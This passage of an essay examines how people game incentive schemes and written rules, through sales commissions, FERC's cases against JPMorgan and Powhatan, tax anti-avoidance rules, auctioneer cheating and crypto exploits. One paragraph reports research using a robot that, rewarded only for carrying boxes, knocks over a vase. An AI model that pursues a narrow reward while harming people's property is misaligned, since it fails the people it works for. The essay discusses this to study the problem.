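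The coin toss works even when participants know both formulas and the odds, whereas a lender who hides a formula has to hope nobody works it out. The designer can also give the losing task some weight. More unequal weights give participants a stronger reason to spread their effort across both tasks, and they increase the risk to anyone who doesn't.

Ederer and colleagues show that randomising beats the best published menu in three limiting cases, provided the designer cares enough about balance. In the first, participants find one task only slightly easier than the other. In the second, they strongly dislike risk and the measures contain little luck. In the third, luck hardly matters or affects both measures almost equally. In these cases, the designer does almost as well as if she knew which task each participant found easier. The paper's numerical results suggest that randomising also does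 better under less extreme conditions.

A published formula does better than a lottery if the designer already knows which task is easier, or if participants mind risk too little to work on both tasks. It also does better if the designer's desire for balance is no stronger than the participants' preference for the easier task. Universities might want applicants who have studied everything, but an employer that would be happy for each worker to specialise has no reason to use a lottery.

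The uncertainty hurts risk-averse participants in two ways. They don't know how the coin toss will turn out, though this matters little to those who balance their efforts. Luck also averages out less. If each of the two measures contains independent luck with a variance of 1, a score that weights them equally contains luck with a variance of 0.5, while a score based on only one has a variance of 1. Employers have to pay more to attract people to a job with such uncertain pay. Exam candidates also bear the risk, but examiners don't have to compensate them.

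The comparison also leaves out complicated formulas. Ederer and colleagues concede that for any such lottery, some published nonlinear formula would give participants the same incentives and cost the designer less. They defend the lottery as much easier to describe and understand, and cite an experiment in which people facing complex pay schemes made worse choices about their effort.

They also describe real cases where predictability seems to have helped people game a measure. The magazine U.S. News publishes the weights in its ranking of American law schools. Some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students, which raised the median test score, and by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates, which raised the employment figure. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would stop fully disclosing its method. Two British researchers had already recommended more randomness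 in assessing English hospitals. These cases make the theory plausible, but they don't test whether less predictable scoring would have reduced the gaming.

### What quarterly bonuses cost a software company

The evidence that strong rewards do harm is better. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied a leading vendor of enterprise software, the large systems companies buy to run their operations. The vendor paid salespeople a higher commission rate as they sold more within a quarter. Such systems can take years to sell. Kwak (2014), who had worked in the industry, writes in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that salespeople care more about how their commissions are calculated than about almost anything else.

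Suppose a salesperson's commission is 5% on the first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. Once the salesperson has sold $500,000, a $350,000 deal earns $52,500. The same deal would earn only $17,500 as the first sale of the next quarter, so the salesperson is tempted to offer the customer 10% off for signing now. The commission would still be $47,250, but the company would lose $35,000 in revenue on a deal it might have closed at full price a few weeks later.

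Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial incentive to close a deal. He estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. He also checked whether the vendor was charging customers different prices for reasons of its own, and found that this did not explain the pattern.

The estimate measures a cost of the scheme and leaves out any extra sales that the high rates produced. It is also evidence against one form of strong reward, a commission rate that varies. A constant rate, even a high one, would pay the same percentage in either quarter and remove this reason to rush the deal. Gibbons notes more generally that when pay is not proportional to output, incentives change from day to day with the total so far. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, find that proportional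 pay is the most profitable kind when a participant can freely make output riskier, is indifferent to risk and cannot be charged for bad results. Their reasoning extends to participants who can shift output over time.

Quotas also affect sales managers. A manager who is close to a quota has a personal reason to keep weak subordinates and lower their targets. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2015) used data from 244 firms to estimate that this motive explained 13% to 15% of both quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

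An employer can also make a reward feel stronger without changing the amount. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses either afterwards or in advance. Dealerships paid in advance had to return the money if they missed their targets. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers estimated that paying in advance cut sales by 5%, or $45 million in revenue over four months, although behavioural economists had proposed that the threat of a loss would make people more productive. Pierce and colleagues describe the estimates as somewhat imprecise, but they also show how the threat of losing a bonus can increase the incentive to game it.

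### The real effort that weak rewards lose

Critics of weak rewards can point to cases where strong ones worked. The economist Edward Lazear found that output rose when a company that installed car windscreens replaced salaries with piece rates. People worked harder, and the company attracted and kept more of the workers who did well under piece rates.

The models also support the critics to some extent. In the example with gaming, cutting the rate from 1 to 0.2 cuts real work by 80%. The designer accepts that loss only because the gaming would do even more harm. The homeowner's fixed fee works only because the contractor is willing to work eight hours without a bonus. If he would do nothing without one, a flat fee would buy neither care nor speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom state explicitly that they depart from earlier models by assuming that people get some pleasure from work, up to a limit.

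Gibbons replies that not all jobs are as narrow and easy to monitor as fitting windscreens. The case for weak rewards therefore depends on how much of what matters the measure covers. Where it covers nearly everything, as it apparently did for windscreens, f and g point in almost the same direction, and the formula gives a strong reward.

Employers can also recover some of the lost effort without rewarding a bad measure more strongly. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating the tasks. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught higher-order thinking, the school could pay the first by test scores and the second a flat salary, and neither could neglect one task for the other. They admit this is not always possible, because the same factory worker decides both how quickly and how carefully to make goods.

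Another solution is to make the participant an owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for profit or sales. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant run down, but a franchisee can safely have the stronger reward because he or she owns the restaurant's long-term value and would bear that loss.

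A supervisor's judgement can cover some of what a measure omits. Lincoln Electric, where a typist had once hit a single key through her lunch break, became well known for paying by the piece, but Gibbons notes that about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's assessment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Workers can't sue over such an assessment, so they have to trust that the company values its reputation enough to pay what they have earned.

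## The case for enforcing a rule's purpose

At Lincoln Electric, supervisors judged afterward what the piece rate didn't measure. Courts and regulators can do something similar for public rules. On this view, no written rule covers every case, so someone must have the power to judge whether a participant's conduct defeated the rule's purpose and, if it did, take back the profit. The designer then doesn't have to foresee every loophole or weaken a reward that works well for honest participants.

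The power to enforce a rule's purpose also makes punishment possible. An employer cannot normally punish someone for using a loophole, but could if the contract also banned conduct that defeats the contract's purpose. Suppose a loophole earns 10 and the authorities catch half the people who use it. If they only take back the 10, the loophole still earns 5 on average. If they also fine each person they catch 10, the average gain falls to zero.

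### Why written rules have gaps

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore modelled the problem in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). A buyer and a seller agree today on a later sale. The item's value and cost will depend on circumstances too complicated to describe in advance. Both parties will see these circumstances when they arise, but neither can prove them to a court, so the contract cannot make the price depend on them. The parties have to renegotiate later, and each invests too little in the meantime because the other will capture part of the benefit. In later work, Hart and Moore asked who should have the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and their usual answer was the owner of the assets involved.

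Their theory explains why contracts have gaps, but it does not show that courts can fill them, because courts in the model lack the facts. Enforcing a purpose helps only when conduct is easier to judge afterwards than to describe beforehand, which is often the case. When California's legislators wrote the helmet law, they apparently did not consider that riders might wear helmets on their arms, but anyone who saw a helmet strapped to an elbow could tell that it was not protecting the rider's head.

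The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of precise rules and open standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, is defined before anyone acts. An open standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, is largely defined afterwards, when a court decides a case. The rule costs more to write, but the standard costs more each time someone applies it or asks a lawyer about it. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 per case to apply, and a standard costs 100 to write and 10 per case to apply. The standard is cheaper only if fewer than 100 cases arise. New ways of gaming a rule tend to be rare and varied, so a designer can write precise rules for everyday conduct and use a broad standard to cover the gaming.

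In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield asked why human contracts work as well as they do. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path, while a human worker paid only for the same task would walk around it. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker knows that colleagues, the employer and, if necessary, a court would treat care for the employer's property as part of the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some equivalent of these norms and institutions, because designers cannot close every gap by writing better rewards.

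### JPMorgan's power plants

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States. In 2013 it settled a case against a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan over how the subsidiary sold power in California and the Midwest.

California's market operator collects bids from power plants each day, chooses which plants to run the next day, and normally pays them the market price. When that price was less than a chosen plant had bid, the operator made up the difference with a "make-whole" payment. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), the purpose was to ensure that any plant the operator called on would at least recover its fixed costs of starting up and running at its minimum level.

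JPMorgan had rented two gas plants at Huntington Beach that cost about $45 per megawatt-hour to run, while the market price averaged $30 to $35. From January to August 2010 they seldom ran, and they lost money. In September the bank began bidding differently. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the method, and the bank admitted these facts:

1. For the first 91 megawatt-hours in each hour, the least a plant could produce, the bank asked about $90 each. This was twice its estimated cost and the most the rules allowed.
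2. For the rest of the plant's output, up to about 225 megawatt-hours, it bid minus $30, which amounted to offering to pay the operator to take the power. Averaged over the full output, the bid came to less than $19, so the operator's software chose the plant as a cheap one.
3. On the day itself, the bank bid slightly more than the expected market price to buy back everything above the minimum. It usually succeeded, and the plant ran at its minimum.
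4. The make-whole formula included a factor for how much of the extra power a plant had delivered. The factor was now zero, so the negative bids did little to reduce the payment. The bank collected its full $90 and kept the market revenue as well.

Suppose the market price is $32 on both days. In one hour, a plant spends about $4,100 to produce 91 megawatt-hours and sells them for about $2,900, losing $1,200. With a make-whole payment of $8,200, it makes a profit of $7,000. On 22 September 2010, one of the actual plants lost $34,605 at market prices and made $125,382 after the payment. Over six months, the payments turned a loss of $7.6 million at the two plants into a profit of $27 million, before rent. Staff projected that the bank could earn between $1.5 billion and $2 billion by 2018 if it kept getting similar results at all its Californian plants.

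The operator got its rules changed in 2011 to block the method, but the bank had others. In one, the bank bid minus $30 for the last hours of the day, so the operator scheduled the bank's plants to run at high output until midnight. The bank then asked $999 for the next two hours, when the market price was about $12. The plants could not shut down instantly, so the operator's software kept buying their power at $999 as they slowed down. FERC investigated 12 such strategies, 10 of which the bank began during the investigation.

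When the operator's market monitor asked about the September bids, bank staff replied that they wanted the operator to choose the plants and to respond to prices on the day. They didn't mention the make-whole payments. JPMorgan settled without admitting or denying that it had broken the law. *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, written by lawyers and published on JD Supra, notes in the bank's defense that the bids appeared to comply with the operator's rules and that the payment formulas were entirely objective. The operator found a flaw in its formula in 2011.

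FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the bids were fraudulent because they only looked cheap. The bank expected to lose money on them at market prices and made them to trigger payments meant for plants that were trying to earn money in the market. The operator got nothing extra for those payments, and the negative bids displaced other plants. Staff also found one ordinary rule violation in the Midwest, where the bank had stated that a plant had to run for at least 20 hours at a time when the true minimum was four.

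The bank gave up $125 million in alleged profits and paid a $285 million penalty. Another firm expecting the same terms would lose money on such a scheme, on average, if its chance of getting caught were above about 30%.

### Powhatan's circular trades

The other case began with a refund by PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in 13 states from Illinois to North Carolina. PJM charges for the electricity that power lines lose as heat. It bases the charge on the cost of the last unit lost, which is higher than the average, so it collects more than the losses cost. Returning to each participant what it had paid for losses would have cancelled the incentive the charge was meant to create. In 2009 FERC instead approved a plan to share the surplus according to how much electricity each participant delivered, exported or traded using transmission it had paid for.

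Some of these trades were purely financial. In a contract called "up-to congestion", a trader pays today's price difference between two places and receives tomorrow's. In an example from FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2014), the difference today is $10, so the trader gains $10 if it rises to $20 and loses $5 if it falls to $5. FERC permitted such bets because traders who predict prices well push the day-ahead price towards the price on the day, which makes the market more efficient. Power companies could also use the contracts to insure against changes in the price difference.

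Houlian Chen, a trader with a doctorate in power engineering, had made cautious bets of this kind for years. In October 2009 he noticed that he was receiving the refund. He began trading larger volumes in pairs, from A to B and from B to C, where A and C were neighbouring places whose prices usually moved together. On 30 May 2010 those prices diverged, and he and his investors lost about $176,000. From June he paired each trade from A to B with an equal trade from B to A, so that any price changes would cancel out.

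FERC's totals imply that the refund averaged roughly 60 cents per megawatt-hour and the charges roughly 30 cents. At those rates, a pair of trades of 100 megawatt-hours each, made when the price difference is $10, gives these results:

| | Difference rises to $20 | Difference falls to $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade from A to B | +$1,000 | −$500 |
| Trade from B to A | −$1,000 | +$500 |
| Charges | −$60 | −$60 |
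| Refund | +$120 | +$120 |
| Profit | $60 | $60 |

Because the profit was nearly certain, Chen could multiply the volume of his trades. For every megawatt he traded for one of his own funds, he traded 20 for Powhatan Energy Fund, whose owners included the investor Kevin Gates. Gates described the business as "moving electricity around in a circle". In two months the trades took up more than 16.6 million megawatt-hours of transmission service, over a tenth of all the day-ahead reservations in PJM. They reduced everyone else's share of the refund by more than $10 million, and four companies lost more than $500,000 each.

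FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015) rejects several defences offered by Powhatan and Chen. They argued that the trades carried some risk, because PJM might accept one trade of a pair and refuse the other, and that Chen hoped for a large profit if this happened. FERC answered that it had not happened in about 12,000 pairs, that no message from the time mentioned such a plan, and that Chen had testified that he tried to avoid it.

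They also argued that they had deceived nobody, since PJM could see every trade, no rule prohibited the trades, and the refund was part of a trade's return like any other payment. FERC replied that Chen had submitted each trade separately, in the same form as a genuine bet, so PJM's system could not automatically tell that two trades cancelled out. Powhatan called exploiting loopholes a "time-honored tradition" that helps rule-makers by exposing their mistakes. It also complained that it had received no fair warning, an objection central to the case for holding everyone to the written rules.

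Its most awkward point for FERC was that, before the commission approved the refund, some market participants had warned that sharing the surplus by volume would encourage traders to trade for the refund alone. Others gave assurances that this wouldn't happen, and FERC's staff maintained that the commission had approved the plan with those assurances in mind. The case is therefore not a plain example of an unforeseen loophole, since FERC had heard the warning and still left such trades possible.

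In May 2015 FERC fined Chen and the three funds $29.8 million and ordered them to give up $4.7 million in profits. Powhatan refused to pay, and FERC sued. Sidley's *FERC v. Powhatan Energy Fund, LLC Saga Ends With Default Judgment* covers the rest of the case. The parties disputed until 2020 whether FERC had sued in time. Chen settled in 2021 for $600,000, without admitting or denying a violation. Powhatan went bankrupt in 2022, and in 2023 a court awarded FERC the full $20.3 million it had sought from the fund, because Powhatan no longer contested the claim. FERC had agreed not to collect anything outside the bankruptcy. The case ended without a trial on whether the trades were fraudulent.

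### Defining a wrong without a list

Congress gave FERC its authority over market manipulation in 2005, after the energy company Enron had gamed California's market. In one Enron scheme, called Death Star, traders scheduled power in a circle to collect credits, much as Chen did later. Enron had argued that a regulator should specify forbidden conduct in advance. FERC responded in 2004 that this approach would let it pursue only "last year's misconduct".

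FERC's rule instead forbids fraud in connection with the electricity trade, and requires proof of a guilty state of mind. FERC modelled it on a rule against securities fraud, but defined fraud to include any action "for the purpose of impairing, obstructing, or defeating a well-functioning market". A participant can therefore commit fraud without lying or breaking any other rule. National Law Review's *FERC Finds Manipulation Violations by Company and Trader that Complied with Tariff* (2015) summed up Powhatan's offence as failing to further the goals of the market's design.

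FERC looked for similar signs in both cases. The transactions lost money without the side payment and gave the market nothing in return, and the participants had changed their behaviour to collect the payment. Internal messages and projections showed the participants knew where the profit came from. FERC considers a participant's business reasons as evidence of intent, but a legitimate business purpose is not in itself a defence.

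Many countries have a similar provision in tax law, called a general anti-avoidance rule. Canada adopted one in 1988, and in 2005 its Supreme Court set out three questions for applying it: whether a transaction produced a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer arranged it primarily for that benefit, and whether it frustrated the purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on. Britain's rule, from 2013, applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, given the policy behind the tax provisions and any shortcomings the arrangements exploit. American law requires that a transaction meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and that the taxpayer have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Chen's pairs would fail a test of that kind with the refund in place of the tax saving, because they left him with no position in the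 market.

These tax rules depend less on accusing anyone of fraud. Their basic remedy is to cancel the tax advantage, although Britain and Canada have since added penalties. California's operator got a comparable remedy when FERC allowed it to recalculate old make-whole payments with a corrected formula, which was expected to recover $52 million, according to Troutman Energy Report. Correcting a formula for future payments stops further losses, but money already paid out can be recovered only if someone can revise past payments.

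### The costs of judging by purpose

The main objection is that honest participants cannot be sure what the standard forbids. FERC penalized only the trades that cancelled exactly, although Chen had been pursuing the refund since February with pairs that nearly cancelled. FERC also held that a trade can be prohibited even if it carries some risk, as long as the risk is too small to matter in practice.

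Suppose another trader expects to earn 20 cents per megawatt-hour by correctly predicting a price difference, pays charges of 30 cents and receives a refund of 60 cents. The trade carries real risk and brings prices closer together, as FERC wants, but it would lose 10 cents without the refund. A cautious firm might avoid it, and the market would lose a useful trade. How often this happens is hard to measure, because trades that nobody makes leave no record.

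The result also depends on how the judge interprets the rule's purpose. In 2011 FERC reviewed a plan by 11 wind farms in Idaho to sell their electricity together with renewable energy credits, immediately buy back the electricity alone at the same place and price, and then sell it to a local utility at a regulated rate. FERC did not consider this manipulation. When Powhatan cited the decision, FERC answered that the wind farms already owned the credits they were selling, whereas Chen had to make pointless trades to obtain his refund. The distinction is reasonable, but a trader could not easily have predicted it. FERC also approves the market's rules, investigates suspected manipulation and makes the first finding of guilt, so it has a reason to blame participants for a badly designed rule.

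Courts can check that power, but only slowly and at great expense. When Powhatan went bankrupt, it had more than $26 million in liabilities and less than $53,000 in cash, according to Montgomery (2022), in *Hedge Fund Hits Ch. 7 In Del. Lugging $26M In FERC Claims*. Boshart (2022) reported that the fund said it could no longer afford to fight over what it called simple spread trades. The penalty may therefore depend partly on the defendant's legal budget. Coaltrain Energy, another firm that FERC pursued over the same refund, settled in 2022 for $4 million with no civil penalty. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Coaltrain Settles with FERC, $4 Million in Disgorgement with No Civil Penalty* (2022) suggests that a defendant with the resources and the will may benefit from forcing FERC to go to court.

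FERC's own hearings, which might be quicker than court, have been on weaker legal ground since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy*. A&O Shearman's *Energy Company Settles Long-Running Dispute With FERC After Jarkesy Decision* (2025) explains that the ruling supported one company's argument that such hearings were unconstitutional. FERC and the company settled in January 2025, after almost nine years. FERC still enforces its rule. In April 2026 it imposed penalties on American Efficient, which it had accused of collecting payments for energy efficiency projects that did not reduce energy use. FERC had first proposed a penalty of $722 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Enforcement*.

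Some safeguards reduce these drawbacks. Canada's Supreme Court held that taxpayers get the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether a transaction is abusive. In Britain, the tax authority must seek an independent panel's opinion before it applies the anti-avoidance rule. Participants can also ask for a ruling in advance, as the Idaho wind farms did. In March 2010 Chen told Gates he was worried that they might have to repay the refunds. Gates suggested contacting a law firm, FERC or PJM, but according to FERC's staff, nobody did.

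## The case for holding everyone to the rules as written

Powhatan's complaint that nobody had warned it never went to trial. People who believe written rules should bind everyone would have decided the case in its favour. They hold that participants agree to the published rules and owe nothing to the designer's unstated wishes. PJM had promised to share its surplus by trading volume, and Chen traded the volume, so on this view he was entitled to the refund. They would also say the designer should bear the cost of a bad rule, because she could have written a better one.

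Making rule-writers bear the losses from flaws in their rules also gives them a reason to write carefully. Suppose an exchange can spend 5 on a review that would find a flaw in its rules. Without the review, there is a 10% chance that somebody will use the flaw to take 100. If the exchange must bear the loss itself, it expects to lose 10, so it pays for the review. If a court would recover 80 of the 100, the exchange expects to lose only 2 and skips the review. Similarly, when a contract term has two reasonable meanings, courts often choose the one less favourable to the party that drafted it.

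This reasoning is weaker when the rule author's mistake costs somebody else money. Chen's refunds left less money for other companies in the market, which had not written the rule, so letting him keep the refunds would have taught PJM little about drafting.

### Fair notice

People should be able to find out what a rule forbids before they act. American courts treat this as part of due process, a constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the state. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two television networks because the Federal Communications Commission had adopted its stricter policy on isolated swear words and brief nudity only after the broadcasts.

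The argument appeals especially to people who work with new technology, which has few specific rules. The advocacy group DeFi Education Fund (2025) wrote a brief supporting the acquittal of two brothers accused of a cryptocurrency fraud. According to Inner City Press (2025), the brief argues that due process requires the government to impose new rules on novel technologies by making laws, not by prosecuting people.

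Fair notice is a better argument against punishment than against repayment. Chen worried in March 2010 that he might have to return the refunds, so he had some warning that his claim to them was doubtful. He had much less warning of a multimillion-dollar penalty. A regulator that only took back the profit would largely answer the complaint about notice, but would do little to deter other traders.

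### The right to pay less tax

The best-known statement of a right to use the rules to one's own advantage comes from tax law. The Duke of Westminster replaced part of his servants' wages with payments under a deed, promised for seven years whether or not they kept working for him. He could deduct these payments from his taxable income, but not wages. In 1935 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the deduction. Lord Tomlin wrote that everyone is entitled, if he can, to arrange his affairs so that he owes less tax.

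The reasoning is that a tax takes people's property by force, and only the words the legislature enacted authorise it. If those words do not cover an arrangement, the taxpayer owes nothing on it, even if the treasury hoped to collect. For example, someone who moves savings into a tax-free account does not have to give a reason.

American lawyers often quote Judge Learned Hand's 1934 statement that there is not even "a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes", which comes from an opinion in which he ruled against the taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory. She had set up a company, moved shares into it and dissolved it within days to pay the lower tax on a capital gain instead of the tax on a dividend. Each step matched the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation. Hand held that the statute meant reorganisations carried out for a business purpose, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1935.

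Courts have both recognised and limited the right. The Duke's servants gained a legal claim to seven years of payments, whereas Gregory's company only passed shares along. General anti-avoidance rules have since narrowed the right further in many countries, but the state must still show why an arrangement that fits the words of the law should fail.

### When the auctioneer cheats

Designers can exploit a mechanism too. Hurwicz required that no participant profit from cheating that could pass for honest behaviour. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) applies the same test to the auctioneer.

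Suppose Ana values an item at 10, Ben values it at 7, and both bid honestly in a sealed second-price auction. Ana should win and pay 7. But the auctioneer, who has read both bids, can tell Ana that the second-highest bid was 9.99, which cuts her gain from 3 to 0.01. Ana can't detect the lie, because she would have paid the same if Ben had really bid 9.99. Ben knows only that he lost. An accomplice who planted a false bid beforehand would have to guess how high to go, and a bid of 11 would have beaten Ana's and lost the seller the sale. The auctioneer avoids that risk by inventing the bid after seeing Ana's.

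Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder observes has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe departure.

An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full postal bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. A trade newsletter reported that some online advertising auctions raised the minimum price after the bids had arrived. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented bids to make demand look higher.

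Bidders who expect to be cheated will stop bidding honestly. If the auctioneer always charges the winner almost the full bid, she is in effect running a first-price auction. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, Ana does best to bid 5 and Ben to bid 3.5. The auctioneer collects 5, although an honest second-price sale would have brought her 7. Averaged over all possible values, both auctions bring in about 6.67. Cheating that bidders expect therefore earns the auctioneer nothing extra on average, and bidders have to guess about their rivals again.

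An openly first-price auction removes the auctioneer's opportunity to cheat by inventing bids, because the winner pays her own bid. An ascending auction discourages this, because the auctioneer does not know when the last real bidder will quit and may lose the sale if she invents a bid.

Suppose Ben drops out at 12. Ana's value is then equally likely to be anywhere from 12 to 20. The auctioneer can sell to her at 12 or use an invented bid to push the price to 13. Ana stays in with probability 7/8, so the bluff brings in 13 × 7/8 on average, or about 11.4, which is less than 12. If Ben had dropped out at 7, pushing the price to 10 would have succeeded with probability 10/13 and brought in about 7.7 on average, which is more than 7. Bluffing raises average revenue only when the price is below 10, and the auctioneer can get that extra revenue openly by announcing a minimum price of 10 before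 the sale.

Akbarpour and Li prove a trilemma for auctions that earn the highest possible expected revenue. Such an auction can have any two of three properties: it can take place in a single round of sealed bids, be strategy-proof, or be credible. It cannot have all three. The proof assumes that only the winner pays and that bidders' values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution. With the right minimum price, each standard auction has two of the properties:

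| Auction | Single round of sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only mechanisms where participants report their private information, but it is less useful when the auctioneer might break the rules. In a strategy-proof auction of this kind, the winner's payment depends on other people's reports, and only the auctioneer sees them all, so she could overstate them to raise the price without being caught. In an ascending auction, she never learns how much more the winner would have paid.

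Even a first-price auction may be open to manipulation by the seller if her costs are private. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) proves that no revenue-maximising sealed-bid auction is credible in that case, because the seller can change her minimum price after seeing the bids without any bidder noticing.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes a cryptographic auction by Ferreira and Weinberg that is strategy-proof, credible and revenue-maximising under somewhat stricter assumptions about bidders' values. Bidders first commit to hidden bids on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and reveal them later, so the auctioneer cannot invent a bid after reading the others.

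Supporters of written rules conclude that a designer who keeps discretion after seeing the results will use it to benefit herself. That is a good argument against letting an exchange cancel whichever trades it regrets. It has some force against FERC, which approves market rules and then judges the people who used them. It has less force against an independent court, which gains nothing from either result. It also does not show that participants should keep what they gain from a designer's mistake.

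### "Code is law" and The DAO

Blockchains made it possible to bind designers much more tightly to their own rules. On Ethereum, one of the largest, people can publish programs called smart contracts, which hold money and pay it out automatically. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase "code is law" in 1999 to warn that software controls people's behaviour much as laws do and deserves the same scrutiny. Many cryptocurrency supporters now use the phrase to mean that whatever the code permits is allowed.

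In 2016 The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Its published terms held participants to the rules as written by giving the code priority over any explanation of it. In June somebody used a flaw in the withdrawal code to move about a third of the money into a separate account, where the code locked it for several weeks. In an anonymous letter, a writer whose identity nobody verified claimed the ether as a rightful reward for using a feature of the contract.

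Ethereum's developers responded with new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the change in July. A minority refused and continued the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the original transfer still stands.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the taker was entitled to the money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated The DAO and concluded in 2017 that its tokens were securities, but that was a different question, and it brought no charges. To believers in "code is law", the split was the abuse that code should prevent, because people changed the rules after seeing who had won. Defenders of the split could answer that nobody had to join the new ledger, but on either view the code had force only as long as people chose to run it.

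### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform where users could borrow against their holdings. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of the platform's token, then borrowed about $110 million against his inflated position. He called this a legal trading strategy. According to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, he later returned $67 million in a settlement with the platform's governing organisation.

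A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication). Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place, so that ruling did not settle whether the trades were lawful.

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved a false statement. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* sets out his reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that users had to promise repayment. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, because the platform measured its value automatically.

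Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. They argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compare Mango's code to the programs banks use to approve loans, which people can defraud. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

The decision gives limited support to "code is law". WilmerHale observes in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) that a platform's functions can shape what its users may expect of one another. But the court did not treat Mango's functions as relevant to whether Eisenberg had manipulated the token's price on other platforms.

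### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of automated traders that were themselves trying to profit from other people's pending transactions. The brothers ran validators, the computers that check transactions and add them to Ethereum's ledger. They attracted the traders with bait transactions, then exploited a bug in widely used validator software to see and rearrange the pending trades. This left the traders holding cryptocurrency they could not readily sell.

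Prosecutors called this a bait-and-switch. The defence compared it to "stealing a base in baseball", as Unchained's *Mistrial declared after MEV brothers accused of 25 million exploit* reports. The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025.

At a later hearing, the two sides disagreed about what the written rules were. The network had automatically fined the brothers for an invalid signature they used in the scheme. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that when Clarke asked whether this penalty operated like a rule, a defence lawyer replied that it was only a "disincentive". On his reading, the brothers had paid a fine for a permitted action. The prosecutor pointed out that, according to the software's specifications, it was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks of transactions, and that its makers fixed the bug within 24 hours.

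Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports her finding that prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. She said she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. Because the jury had reached no verdict, the constitutional ban on trying people twice prevents an appeal. Eisenberg's acquittal can be appealed because a reversal would restore the jury's verdict.

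Clarke also noted that the brothers had not traded on "a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". FERC's markets have such a rule, and it covers schemes that involve no lie, so her decision is consistent with FERC's treatment of Chen. Neither her ruling nor Subramanian's binds other judges.

### Is consent to code consent to its errors?

Critics of "code is law" object that people who put money into a smart contract agree to what they understand it to do. Investors in The DAO wanted a fund, and none would knowingly have joined one that let a stranger empty it. Most could not have found the flaw by reading the code. Likewise, a customer who accepts a bank's terms does not agree to let a faulty cash machine give her savings to someone else.

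Defenders reply that the investors accepted a known kind of risk. The DAO's terms gave the code precedence, and it appealed to investors partly because they didn't have to trust managers or judges. An investor who keeps the profits when the code works but goes to court when it fails shifts the risk to everyone who relied on the code. It also isn't always obvious what counts as an error, since a designer who has just lost money has a strong incentive to call an unwelcome feature a bug.

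A Singapore case suggests a middle course. In 2017 a fault on the exchange Quoine led its software to sell bitcoin to a trading firm, B2C2, for about 1/250 of the usual price in ether. Quoine reversed the trades. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to reverse them, because its own terms made completed trades irreversible. The court also considered whether the trades were void for mistake. It decided they were not, because B2C2's programmer had not known when he wrote the trading program that other traders would be acting under a mistake.

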